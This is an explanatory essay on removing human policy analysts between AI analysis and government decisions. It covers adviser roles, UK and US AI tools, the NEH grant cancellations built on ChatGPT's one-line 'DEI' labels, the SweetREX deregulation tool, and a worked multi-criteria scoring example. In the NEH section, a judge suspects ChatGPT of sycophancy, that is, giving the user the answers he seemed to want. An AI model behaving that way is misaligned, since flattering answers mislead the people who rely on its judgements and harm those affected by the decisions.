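# Removing the human analysts between automated analysis and policy action

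## What analysts and advisers do between data and a decision

Policy advisers help a decision-maker, usually a minister or the head of an agency, choose what a government should do. Career officials do most of this work, together with economists, statisticians, lawyers and political advisers. In Britain the arrangement goes back to the Northcote-Trevelyan report of 1854, the founding document of the civil service, which called for permanent officials to "advise, assist, and, to some extent, influence" ministers. *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, an early 2025 paper from the Institute for Government, a think tank, quotes the phrase at its start. The British government has 38,500 policy professionals, according to Nesta, a research and innovation foundation.

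Analysts and advisers turn analysis into advice that a decision-maker can question, and they take those questions back to the analysis. AI systems can now do a version of all this work alone. They take a question, search the research, compare options and return a recommendation within minutes. A government that uses such a system can do without many or all of its analysts and advisers. It is hard to see from outside what the government would lose, because the only record of most of an analyst's work is a short memo.

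### One question, six jobs

Take an ordinary question. A government pays a rent supplement to people who have lost their jobs, and stops it after six months. The minister has read letters from tenants who fell behind in month seven, and asks whether to extend the payment to a year. (The case is imaginary, and so are its figures.)

When a minister asks whether to extend payments for another six months, the analyst can't answer until they know what the minister is worried about, which may be evictions, debt or newspaper coverage. If it's evictions, the analyst needs to estimate how many the extension would prevent, what it would cost, and what else the same money could buy. If the analyst had settled on debt instead, the rest of the analysis would have been different.

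The analyst then has to choose data and a method. Court records include evictions that reach a judge but miss tenants who leave without a court case, for example by moving in with relatives. Payment records cover only people who claimed. The analyst could compare tenants just before and just after the six-month cut-off, or look for a region that once paid for longer, and the two methods may well give different results.

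Suppose the model estimates 2,000 fewer evictions a year. The estimate assumes that rents won't change, though some landlords will charge more once they know the supplement lasts longer. It is also based on data from years when jobs were easy to find. Telling the minister what the model leaves out is a separate task, and a busy analyst can easily skip it because the estimate looks better without those caveats.

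The analyst next sets out the options and trade-offs. Extending the payment for everyone costs £60 million and prevents 2,000 evictions, at £30,000 each. Extending it only for households with children costs £20 million and prevents 1,200, at about £17,000 each. The narrower scheme costs less per eviction prevented, but spending the other £40 million would prevent 800 more, at £50,000 each. Whether that is worth paying is for the minister to decide, and the analyst has to present the figures so that the minister notices the choice.

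Other people who have now seen the draft object to it. A lawyer doubts that the government can exclude childless tenants. Someone who has worked in a benefits office points out that claims take seven weeks to process, so tenants would fall behind anyway. Such objections sometimes change policy. When the British government planned to extend its charge on plastic bags in 2018/19, the first proposal exempted small retailers. According to Nesta, ministers caught the flaw when they commented on the proposal before Cabinet agreement.

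Finally, a named official signs the advice. If evictions haven't fallen a year later, an auditor or a parliamentary committee knows whom to ask. The official knows this while writing the advice, and so has a good reason to recheck the figures.

These jobs rarely happen in this order, and they are usually repeated. Senior officials and ministers press analysts and advisers on how they reached their conclusion, partly to check its quality and partly, as the Institute for Government points out, to expose the trade-offs. If a minister asks what happens to tenants in month thirteen, the analyst may have to go back to the data.

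### The "Siri Humphrey" workgroup

In 2019 eight people at a summer institute on AI and society asked whether an AI could replace the policy analyst. In *Siri Humphrey*, Armstrong, Beretta and colleagues imagined a minister who asks a device for advice and gets an instant briefing. The name combines Siri, Apple's voice assistant, with Sir Humphrey Appleby, the senior civil servant in the television comedy *Yes Minister*.

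They started from a survey in which government analysts had ranked five descriptions of their work. The "synthesizer", who consults many sources and develops a recommendation, came first, and the "technician", who works on raw data, came last. The group thought machines could do a good part of both jobs but doubted that machines could replace the "connector", who builds support for a policy, the "listener", who learns how people feel about it, or the "entrepreneur", who finds a new way to see the problem.

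The group tried the idea on three cases. The first was whether Canada should ban the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks. A machine could probably write the two-page note on this faster than a person, but no better. The second was waiting times in emergency rooms. A machine could predict surges of patients, but this helps only if the hospital has staff to move around. The group suspected that hard political choices about money had held back progress there more than a lack of analysis had. The third was bus services, where automated research could free staff to spend more time consulting the public.

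The group gave up on replacement partly because it expected machines to lack empathy and emotional intelligence for the foreseeable future. Forecasts of that kind tend not to hold up, and the group's own design relied on GPT-2, a text generator far weaker than anything in use today. In *The End of the Policy Analyst?* (Safaei and Longo, 2024), experts judged machine-written briefing notes and found that the tools of the time couldn't produce useful ones unaided. That result is also dated, so the case for human advisers shouldn't rest on it.

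The rest of the argument, about the exchange between adviser and minister, is more convincing. An analyst who reduces two hundred pages to two decides what to drop partly from knowing what this minister believes and worries about. The minister listens to an adviser they trust. A good adviser also helps the minister explain the choice to people who will dislike it. The conversation is part of the analysis because the question changes as they talk. In the rent case, a minister who hears the cost of the wider scheme may realise that they were worried about families with children all along. That changes what counts as a good answer, so the earlier ranking of the options no longer means much.

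A minister may also clear up a good deal by arguing with a chatbot, but a human adviser offers some things that a better model wouldn't automatically provide. The Institute for Government gives the example of hospitals, where a reformer needs to know which parts of the system people are currently gaming and how, and little of that is in writing. An adviser can also take the minister's doubts into a meeting with the finance ministry, and can lose their job over bad advice.

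Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, drew a related distinction in *The Honest Broker* (2007). An issue advocate uses expertise to narrow the choice to one favoured option. An honest broker widens the choice, or at least makes it clearer, and leaves the decision to the decision-maker. On Huawei, the workgroup wanted honest brokerage from both machine and human, meaning a few options with the pros and cons of each and no absolute recommendation. A ranked recommendation, which lists options by score and marks one as best, narrows the choice even if nobody who built it has a favourite.

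### Four degrees of removal

Governments can remove the layer of analysts and advisers to different degrees, and people who argue about "AI in policymaking" often have different degrees in mind. It is useful to distinguish four.

1. AI assists the analyst. Software finds studies or sorts documents, and a person still frames the question, weighs the evidence and writes the advice.
2. The analyst only reviews. Software writes the draft, options included, and a person checks it before it goes to the decision-maker.
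3. The official reads AI output directly. The minister types the question about the rent supplement into a chatbot and acts on an answer that no analyst has seen.
4. Output triggers action. A model's label or score leads to a cancelled payment or a published rule, and nobody with the power to stop it examines the case first.

Reviewing an automated draft is less like writing one with automated help than it seems. A reviewer can correct a wrong figure in the rent paper, but would find it much harder to notice that the paper never considered speeding up the seven-week claims process, because a missing option doesn't show up as an error in the text. The prompt and the model determine the framing and most of the choice of evidence before the reviewer sees the draft. Reviewers can reconsider both if they have the time and knowledge.

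### Where governments stand in 2026

Most of the official British tools assist analysts and advisers. In July 2026 the government's list, *Building better government*, included Consult, which sorts the public's answers to consultations into themes. Central government receives about 23 million such answers a year, and analysing them by hand takes about 75,000 working days and costs £20 million. Parlex, which searches the parliamentary record, had over 700 active users. Scout looks for risks in the paperwork of large projects, and expert reviewers then examine what it finds. Redbox, a general chat tool, reached more than 6,000 officials before the government retired it in 2025, as departments took up commercial products. *Transforming rapid evidence assessments with artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a government prototype for evidence reviews that suggests themes and a structure, then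 gives the user a table of papers to follow up.

Policy Atlas, an experimental tool from Nesta, does more of the synthesis. An official describes a problem, and the tool searches a database of over 400 million academic works and another of over 20 million policy documents. It screens the results, scores the strength of the evidence and returns a review with citations. According to Nesta's *Putting evidence at the centre of policymaking*, roughly 100 people in British departments had tried the tool by September 2026, and it had run more than 1,000 searches. Nesta plans to add the comparison of options and value-for-money analysis, which would have the software do much of the work of weighing trade-offs.

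In the pilots described in *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026), a research officer at the health department reported that the tool had saved a great deal of time in finding the right evidence but hadn't changed the time needed to understand and weigh it. This is one user's report, published by the tool's makers, but it goes against their commercial interests, and they conclude that Policy Atlas doesn't replace an analyst.

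In another British project, the health department and NHS England have been training a decision support tool, software that advises an official who keeps the formal power to decide, on a collection of successful health policies. HSJ, a health-service trade journal, reported that the consultants McKinsey prepared the collection. Whoever picks the successes does part of the analyst's job before any official uses the tool, and a collection of successes may be a poor guide to how similar policies fail.

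Civil servants use AI less in their everyday work than the list of tools suggests. *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* (Bowie, 2026) reports that in the latest survey of British civil servants, about 26% said AI saved them more than an hour a week, while 71% expected it to change their jobs significantly within five years. A union survey of more than 2,000 managers found that nearly two in three had used AI, but nine in ten of those had used it only for basic administrative tasks. Moving beyond pilots has been slow and resource-intensive, according to the Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026). The survey figures may miss some of the use that matters, though. A senior official told Bowie that many civil servants use ChatGPT on their own phones.

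American agencies have gone further, at least in their plans, though some of what they do with AI is simply assistance. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each public comment supports or opposes a proposed rule, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). The law professor Cary Coglianese recalled in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that contractors used to photocopy such comments, cut them up and sort the pieces.

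ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had already drafted one aviation rule with AI. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should go from idea to White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," Zerzan said, according to meeting notes. At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter put Gemini's share of the writing at 80% to 90%. Staff who watched came away thinking their job would be to proofread. One of them recalled that the sample document Gemini produced that day resembled a proposed rule but seemed to lack the regulatory text.

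That arrangement leaves humans only the review, and some officials expect to go further. At a technology summit in January, Justin Ubert, one of the department's managers, said that many people see humans as a "choke point" and predicted that humans would end up monitoring exchanges between AI systems. A deregulation tool called SweetREX, still in development in August 2025, would pick rules to cut, draft the notices, analyse the comments and write the final rule. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes the tool, says the agency would decide whether to require human approval. AI output has already come close to triggering action directly in federal grants, where staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team, had ChatGPT label humanities projects that officials might cancel.

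Direct reading is the hardest degree to track because it requires no procurement or announcement. Dille (2026) reported in November, in *Trump's AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records*, that two senior House Democrats were pressing for records of President Trump's chatbot use. For agencies, National Archives guidance already exempts AI use for "personal convenience" from record-keeping rules, according to Will (2026) in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. If that phrase is read broadly, an official who asks a chatbot for advice could leave less of a trail than one who asks a junior analyst for a note.

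### The case for removing the layer

The translation layer between data and decisions often works less well than a list of its jobs suggests. Laura Gilbert, who used to run data science at 10 Downing Street, has seen it fail first-hand. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) says that more than once "four blokes from the same school" made a policy overnight in a Downing Street room, with pizza and beer, for the government to announce in the morning. At other times, a minister arrives with a confident view based on a misunderstanding, and nobody present has the standing or the incentive to say so.

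Gilbert's costliest example is the British probation reform of 2014. Without a pilot, the Ministry of Justice handed low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies and paid them by results. Reoffending figures take two years to arrive, and nobody can attribute them to a single company, so the contracts paid for something the ministry couldn't properly measure. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefit. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but those who reoffended committed 22% more offences each, and ending the contracts early cost another £467 million. In 2022 the same ministry told prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents", apparently without looking at sixty years of research on labels. Gilbert has found no clean study showing that the word itself reduces reoffending, but a decent process would have found the research and weighed it openly.

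Speed and cost also strengthen the argument for automated analysis. Nesta's comparison of more than 30 policies against obesity took specialists two years, and few ministers can wait that long. Policy Atlas is meant to do such work in a fraction of the time. DOGE's plan, quoted in the Yale Journal on Regulation, claimed that AI could save 93% of the hours spent rescinding rules. That figure is a sales pitch, but even half the saving would be a great deal of public money. Automated analysis can also widen the range of options considered. Policy teams tend to begin with a few familiar ones, and a former deputy director at the Cabinet Office complained to Policy Atlas and Kanders of the "parochial nature of UK policy". A search across the world's policy documents is a remedy for that.

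Human advisers also have power. In the sitcom *Yes Minister*, the civil servant Sir Humphrey governs by deciding what the minister gets to hear. A minister who can look things up in ten minutes is harder to manage and, as the Institute for Government concedes, better able to challenge officials. In the same paper, however, the Institute worries about ministers who grow attached to superficial talking points.

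A fair test compares AI analysis with the advice ministers actually get, some of which is written late at night by people who agree with each other. AI would often do better on that test, particularly where the alternative is no analysis. A model can also criticise a minister's idea when asked, without the career risk or embarrassment an official might face.

Gilbert's stories don't quite support removing the layer. It was already missing in the Downing Street room. In the probation case it did part of its job, since staff objected, but the ministry went ahead anyway. Faster evidence would have helped the people who banned the word "residents" if they had wanted it. It would have helped the ministry much less, because the ministry had already heard the objection and didn't want to listen. The stories do support asking more questions earlier, and AI could help with that while people keep the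 other jobs.

James Ancell, who leads a foresight team in the Cabinet Office, wrote in the Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis* that analysts "might not always stand between the data and the decision-maker", and was unsure how much say they would have in the change. In one of his scenarios, analysts verify everything before it reaches a minister, and in another, ministers serve themselves. A government can move from the first to the second without deciding to. Junior officials learn a subject by gathering and summarising evidence, which is the work AI does fastest, so a department that automates it may later find that few people can check the output. The Institute for Government suggests keeping some of those tasks for juniors at first, and testing apprenticeships or spells on the front line as other ways to learn. The US Department of Transportation has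 less room to do this. ProPublica found that it has had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers, who are among the people one would want checking Gemini's output.

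## Two US cases in which AI output led towards action

In the first three days of April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) to scholars, writers, museums and universities. Staff of DOGE, the cost-cutting team, had used ChatGPT to produce reasons for many of the cancellations. Scholarly associations and grant holders sued, and the court made the government hand over its emails and spreadsheets and let lawyers question its officials under oath. Judge Colleen McMahon quotes this evidence at length in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (7 May 2026), so readers can follow the cancellations almost step by step.

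### How the agency normally decides

Congress created the NEH in 1965 and gave its advisers a role in law. Panels of outside experts read each application first. Programme officers, the agency's staff specialists, then make recommendations, and a council reviews them. The council consists of the chair and 26 private citizens whom the President appoints for their knowledge of or commitment to the humanities. The chair makes the final decision but, with narrow exceptions, must hear from the council before approving or refusing an application.

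Adam Wolfson, a long-serving official who has twice been acting chair, testified that chairs follow the council more than 90% of the time. He said they do so because they trust the experts' earlier review, though the figure alone could also mean that chairs do little checking of their own.

The agency almost never cancelled a grant after awarding it. Wolfson, who worked there for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of terminations, and the ones he remembered involved grantees who had broken the terms of the grant. He knew of no grant that a new administration had cancelled because it disliked the topic.

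### From staff ratings to a cancellation list

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), "environmental justice" and "gender ideology". NEH staff did the first sort themselves, reviewing the grants made since January 2021 and rating each one high, medium, low or not applicable. Michael McDonald, then the acting chair, testified that the purpose was to find grants the agency might terminate. The steps that followed had the same purpose.

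Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders on 12 March. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government before that year, managed grants or judged humanities research. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words he called "Detection Codes", including "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "citizenship" and "melting pot". He sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", labels he later admitted were subjective. On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a spreadsheet called "Biden Grants". It listed 1,295 awards from the previous administration with about $322 million still unpaid, which Cavanaugh thought the government could "presumably" claw back.

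The next day Wolfson sent them the spreadsheet with the staff ratings. It had a column with a short description of each project, and the two men worked from those descriptions. Cavanaugh testified that they looked at the description, the size of the grant and how much money was left to pay. They didn't open the applications, the staff's assessments or the projects' websites.

Staff had marked many of the grants "not applicable", meaning they saw no link to the President's orders. Fox used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among these. He pasted in the descriptions with a fixed prompt that began, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt then asked for a factual reply of under 120 characters, starting with yes or no and followed by a brief explanation. Fox didn't define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood the term. The sheet has more than 1,100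 rows.

It is easy to answer yes when asked whether something relates "at all" to a broad, undefined idea. The Historic Albany Foundation had a grant to restore a house, the oldest surviving building from Albany's Dutch colonial period. ChatGPT linked the grant to DEI on the grounds that the work would preserve and celebrate Dutch colonial architecture and culture. Another grant paid for "How the City Became Plastic", a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes. ChatGPT's output for that grant was "Yes", a summary of the description and the tag "#DEI".

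Two grants for veterans show a more serious kind of error. One was for discussions about Chinese Americans who had served in the Second World War and later wars, and ChatGPT labelled it DEI. The other was for veterans, serving soldiers and people in West Texas to read literature about war. ChatGPT's output for this one was "No", because the project "focuses on veterans", although the first project did too.

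McMahon thought ChatGPT might have been giving Fox the answers he seemed to want, a tendency known as sycophancy, but nobody tested this.

Fox copied the output into his spreadsheets word for word, with the explanations in a column headed "DEI Rationale". He combined these results with the staff ratings to make the list of grants to cancel. Cavanaugh confirmed under oath that a grant related to DEI couldn't be on the "keep" list, so a yes was enough to end a grant. A grant with a no could still lose its funding. About 1,477 grants were on the cancellation lists, and the government spared only about 40 from the Biden years, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein. By the judge's count, 1,057 grants lost their funding because of the DEI label, so several hundred others lost theirs without it.

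### The acting chair objects

On 31 March Fox told McDonald by email that "we're getting pressure from the top" and that he and Cavanaugh would prefer McDonald to stay on their side. Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure. He called the line a "time pressure tactic" and said DOGE generally tried to move fast so that government employees couldn't stall.

McDonald replied the next day that there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding" where the rationale in the spreadsheet made clear that a project had nothing to do with DEI. In the same email he conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

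McDonald didn't know that the rationales came from ChatGPT. He testified that he didn't consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel. When lawyers showed him some of the rationales, he disagreed with several. One concerned a plan to digitise flap books from a medical history library so that readers could still use the flaps. According to the spreadsheet, the plan promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". McDonald said the rationale mischaracterised the grant.

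The government couldn't point to one case in which Fox had read a rationale, disagreed with it and kept the grant. So the two men who had the power to reject the rationales apparently never checked them. McDonald did question them, but in practice he had no power to act on his doubts.

Fox then sent the letters himself, from an email address outside the agency. They carried McDonald's name, and McDonald testified that he hadn't typed the signature. On 3 April Fox reported that 1,208 of the 1,220 notices to organisations had gone out that night. The agency's chief information officer told one grantee that staff like him "didn't realize it was happening".

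The letters didn't contain the rationales. The version in the court's opinion is a form letter with a space for the grant number. It told grantees that the agency was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda. It also claimed that the grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms, without saying how. A grantee who lost money for a book couldn't learn from the letter that a one-line answer about DEI had put the grant on the list, so they couldn't point out that the answer was wrong.

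### What the court decided

McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs without a trial because the important facts weren't in real dispute. She found the cancellations unlawful on three grounds. First, they violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A new administration may set priorities for future grants, but when a programme exists to fund private expression, the government may not take a grant back because it dislikes the viewpoint or because a political opponent's administration awarded it. Second, the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because DOGE had used race, religion, sex and similar traits as reasons to cancel. Third, DOGE had no legal power over the grants. Congress gave that power to the NEH's chair, and the President's orders setting up DOGE only let it advise.

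Government lawyers had suggested that if anyone had sorted grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. The judge scathingly compared this argument to the excuses of Flip Wilson's comic character Geraldine, who blamed the devil for whatever she did, and of lawyers who blame AI for made-up cases in their briefs. "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument", she wrote. DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so the classifications were the government's own.

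ChatGPT had plainly made mistakes, but the plaintiffs didn't need to show that. Some grants were arguably labelled correctly, at least if DEI covers any work on the history of a minority. Cancelling them was still unlawful because the government had used the label as a reason to punish speech, and a more accurate model would not have changed that.

The court did not decide whether the government had also acted arbitrarily, the usual claim in American law when an agency reasons badly or hardly at all. Recent Supreme Court orders had made it unclear whether the lower court had jurisdiction over that claim, and the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether an agency with full legal authority could base a decision on one-line explanations from a chatbot.

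McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices and barred it from cancelling the same grants again on similar grounds. She didn't order it to pay the money immediately, because claims for payment under a grant may belong in a different court.

The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a running summary of the case. The appeal was still open in late August, so a higher court may change the result. Earlier in August, the judge ordered the government to hold back 2.5% of the grant money for possible legal fees; the plaintiffs had asked for 15%. One of them, the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), has a separate appeal over the NEH offices and programmes that the administration closed.

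ChatGPT's part in this became public only because of a court order. The government first produced a record of the decision with 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. In December 2025 the judge ruled that record incomplete, and the government then produced about 3,700 more documents. If the grantees hadn't sued, the public might know only that the NEH had changed its priorities.

### SweetREX and deletion as the default

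At the NEH, DOGE staff improvised with a chatbot and some spreadsheets. SweetREX, the tool that would pick federal rules to cut and draft the paperwork, would turn a similar procedure into software. In the version its promoters pitched to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the tool marks each rule as one to keep, delete or partly delete. Deletion is the default, and officials who disagree have to explain why in a spreadsheet column. Whether HUD has used the tool is unconfirmed, so for now one can judge only the design.

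Suppose a specialist at HUD opens the spreadsheet and finds that the tool has marked a rule on smoke alarms in rented flats for deletion. (The rule is invented.) The deletion stands unless the specialist works out what the rule does and which law it rests on, then writes a case that persuades whoever reads the column. That may not happen if the specialist is on leave or has two hundred other rows to get through, or if the person who understood the rule no longer works there.

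The default therefore determines which mistakes go uncorrected. If the tool wrongly marks a rule for deletion, someone has to notice and argue for keeping it, whereas officials can still repeal a wrongly kept rule the next year. Restoring a deleted rule is likely to take much longer, because an agency generally has to go through rulemaking again. "Partly delete" creates another problem, since the remaining sentences still have to work without the deleted ones.

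The burden could reasonably fall on the people who want to keep a rule, because officials tend to defend rules they wrote or have administered for years, and very little might ever be repealed if every deletion needed a written argument. Legislatures do something similar with sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date unless they renew it. But a sunset clause is public from the start, and elected members vote on the renewal. With SweetREX, the default would apply to rules that nobody had marked to expire. American agencies also normally have to give a reason for repealing a rule, and an empty cell in the objections column does not provide one.

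McDonald was in much the same position as the HUD specialist. The grants on the list would be cancelled unless he could show that they had nothing to do with DEI. He objected in writing, but it made no difference.

### What ChatGPT added, and what people chose

Most of the evidence suggests that people, more than the chatbot, were responsible for the cancellation of the NEH's humanities grants. Before Fox ran any prompts, the agency's staff had rated its grants for possible termination, Fox had his list of the "craziest" ones, and Cavanaugh had his spreadsheet of Biden-era awards. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate". In a court filing, the plaintiffs said that Cavanaugh had prepared weekly "deletions scorecards" and sent them to DOGE's leaders, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. People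 who report to their bosses every week on how much they have cancelled will probably find things to cancel whatever tool they use.

The keyword list was also about as crude as the prompt. A search for "equality" or "citizenship" needs no AI, and it picks up a good deal of ordinary American history. Several hundred of the cancelled grants had no DEI label at all. Without ChatGPT, most of the cancellations would probably still have happened, and they would still have been illegal, because DOGE had no authority over the grants.

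ChatGPT did save time, though perhaps less than one would think. Someone who spent two minutes on each description could have written 1,100 one-line reasons in about a week. A week mattered to DOGE, which took only about three weeks from the first meeting to the last letters, but two men could have found the time.

They would have had more trouble finding someone to write the reasons. The NEH's own staff had already looked at these grants and marked them "not applicable". A specialist told to explain why a Dutch colonial house was a DEI project would have had to make something up, and might have refused or complained to a colleague. ChatGPT produced a sentence for it anyway. The staff might have gone along, since they had rated the grants when asked, or Fox might have written the sentences himself. Still, anyone writing a thousand bad reasons by hand would have had many chances to notice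 that they were bad.

ChatGPT also gave each case what looked like a reason. Someone reading a bare list of 1,477 grants would ask why each one was there. A rationale beside each grant seems to answer that question, so anyone who objects has to explain what is wrong with the rationale. McDonald did this in his email, his one written objection. He argued that some of the rationales, which he wrongly assumed a person had written, failed to show a DEI component. He didn't challenge the idea of cancelling grants for DEI, though the President's orders may have left him little room to do so.

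The use of AI made DOGE's work easier to challenge in one respect. Fox's prompt and the replies survived in a spreadsheet, so the court could read the exact question and see that it did not define "DEI". If two men had read down the column and made the judgements themselves, they might have left no record of their reasoning. The AI's rationales were also so poor that they helped the plaintiffs. A current model would probably not link a book on plastic and building codes to DEI. But it could also write a far more convincing rationale for cancelling the grants that the officials most wanted to cancel, and someone in McDonald's position would then find it harder to say what was wrong.

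A better tool wouldn't have given McDonald's objection any more weight. Similarly, staff objected to the British probation reform in time, but the ministry went ahead. SweetREX would at least include a column for objections, but the pitch to HUD doesn't specify who would read it or whether anything written there could stop a deletion.

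## How data become a ranked list, and where the choices enter

At the NEH, ChatGPT gave each grant a yes or a no, but most policy choices involve several goals, so a ranked recommendation is usually based on a score for each option. Analysts were scoring options long before AI, using multi-criteria decision analysis, and Britain has two official guides to the method. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) covers it in general. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) supplements the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for judging spending plans.

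A language model can rank policies without showing any arithmetic. Working through a case by hand first makes it easier to see what is missing from such a ranking.

### Three options for a hot summer

In another invented example, a health minister wants fewer people to die in heatwaves. Option A puts cooling in hospitals and care homes. It would save 40 lives a year for £100 million, with 10% of the benefit going to the poorest fifth of the population. Option B pays nurses to visit older people who live alone. It would save 30 lives for £60 million, with 20% of the benefit going to the poorest fifth. Option C fits shutters to flats in poor districts. It would save 20 lives for £40 million, with 40% of the benefit going to the poorest fifth.

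People have already made many choices by this point. The minister chose the goal, and could have chosen another, such as fewer hospital admissions. Analysts drew up the options, and a policy that nobody listed can't be ranked. They also chose the indicators, or what to measure. The minister may have asked for a "fair" plan, and an analyst defined that as the share of the benefit that goes to the poorest fifth. Finally, experts predicted the effects. The 40 lives are an estimate, and ranked lists rarely show its error bars.

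The British method gives these jobs to different people. A commissioner is responsible for the question. Subject experts estimate how well each option performs, and the Government Analysis Function wants them to keep their own preferences out of the estimates. Other people, whom the guide calls decision stakeholders, supply the preferences. A trained analyst runs the meetings, and an independent reviewer checks the work. An official who asks a chatbot to rank the three options gets estimates and preferences together in one reply and can't easily tell them apart.

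### One score per option

Lives and pounds can't be added together, so the next step puts every criterion on a common scale. The simplest way is to give the best option on each criterion a 1 and the worst a 0, and to score the others in proportion between them. Option B's cost of £60 million is two thirds of the way from the worst cost (£100 million) to the best (£40 million), so B gets 0.67 for cost.

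| Option | Lives saved | Cost (£m) | Share to poorest fifth | Lives, rescaled | Cost, rescaled | Equity, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 100 | 10% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 60 | 20% | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| C | 20 | 40 | 40% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A formula then combines the rescaled numbers into one score per option:

Sᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ(xᵢⱼ)

Here i stands for an option and j for a criterion. The predicted effect of option i on criterion j is xᵢⱼ, for example the £60 million for B. The function vⱼ turns that effect into a number from 0 to 1. The weight wⱼ is how much criterion j counts relative to the others, and the weights add up to 1. Σⱼ means "add up over all the criteria", and Sᵢ is the option's score. The software sorts the options from highest score to lowest.

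The experts supply the effects, x. Analysts choose the shape of v, which need not be the straight line used in the heatwave example. The Government Analysis Function's guide uses a curve for a crisis call centre, where going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points out of 100 and going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. The decision-maker, or people they trust to do it, should set the weights.

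Adding up the scores also assumes that the criteria are independent, so that a given share for the poorest is worth the same however many people the policy saves. A scheme that saved one life, in the poorest fifth, would get full marks for equity. Most ministers would object that the share matters more when the benefit is large. The Government Analysis Function advises analysts asking about preferences to listen for the words "it depends", because a simple sum may then be the wrong formula.

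The weights now decide the winner.

| Weights (lives / cost / equity) | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | A |
| 0.5 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | tie |
| 0.4 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | C |
| 0.5 / 0.4 / 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | B |

Any of the three options can win on the same facts. The choice of indicator can also change the winner. Suppose the analyst had measured equity by the number of lives saved among the poorest fifth, and that lives saved are split in the same way as the rest of the benefit. The options would then save 4, 6 and 8 lives in that group. B's equity score would rise from 0.33 to 0.5, and B would win with an overall score of 0.54 instead of tying with the other two.

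### The price inside a weight

Converting the weights into prices makes it easier to judge whether lives deserve 0.6 or 0.4. The options differ by up to 20 lives, so with a weight of 0.6 each life saved adds 0.03 to the score. They also differ by up to £60 million, so with a weight of 0.2 each million saved adds about 0.0033. One life therefore counts as much as £9 million. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, a life counts as much as £4 million, and at the tie, £6 million. A minister may well have a view on whether the government should pay £9 million to save a life, and can defend that view in parliament.

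Fairly small changes in the weights can change which option wins. The government's Green Book supplement has a teaching example with four options and four criteria, in which option A beats option C by 85 points to 78.5. When the analysts change the weights, none by more than ten percentage points, C wins by 83 to 82.5. The example also seems to contain a mistake, perhaps a typing error. C's score on the first criterion is 40 in one table and 80 in the next, with no explanation. If 40 is right, A wins with both sets of weights. Someone who saw only the final ranking could not find any such mistake.

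The heatwave example is looser than British rules allow. The Government Analysis Function wants analysts to keep cost out of the weighted sum and compare it with the total benefit afterwards. For public spending, the Treasury lets them use the method only to narrow a long list, and requires cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis for the shortlist. It also rejects "simple scoring and weighting", in which people give marks and weights without a clear idea of what the scale means. A chatbot's table of marks out of ten, with a total at the bottom, would usually count as this.

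### A useless option changes the winner

With the earlier weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, A wins. Someone then adds option D, a programme of ornamental fountains that would cost £100 million and save no lives, with 10% of its benefit going to the poorest fifth. D is no better than A on any criterion and far worse on lives saved, so it should rank last without changing the order of the other options.

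It does come last, with a score of 0, but A now has 0.60, B 0.65 and C 0.70. Option C has moved from the bottom of the list to the top, although nobody has changed a weight or learned anything new about A, B or C. Decision analysts call this rank reversal.

The cause is the change in the scale for lives. The worst option used to save 20 lives, and that was the zero point. D saves none, so the scale now runs from 0 to 40 lives instead of 20 to 40. The weight on lives is still 0.6, but it is spread over twice the range, so each life counts for half as much as before. B's score for lives rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and C's from 0 to 0.5, while A stays at the maximum of 1. In money, the price of a life drops from £9 million to £4.5 million, which is below the £6 million at which A and C tie.

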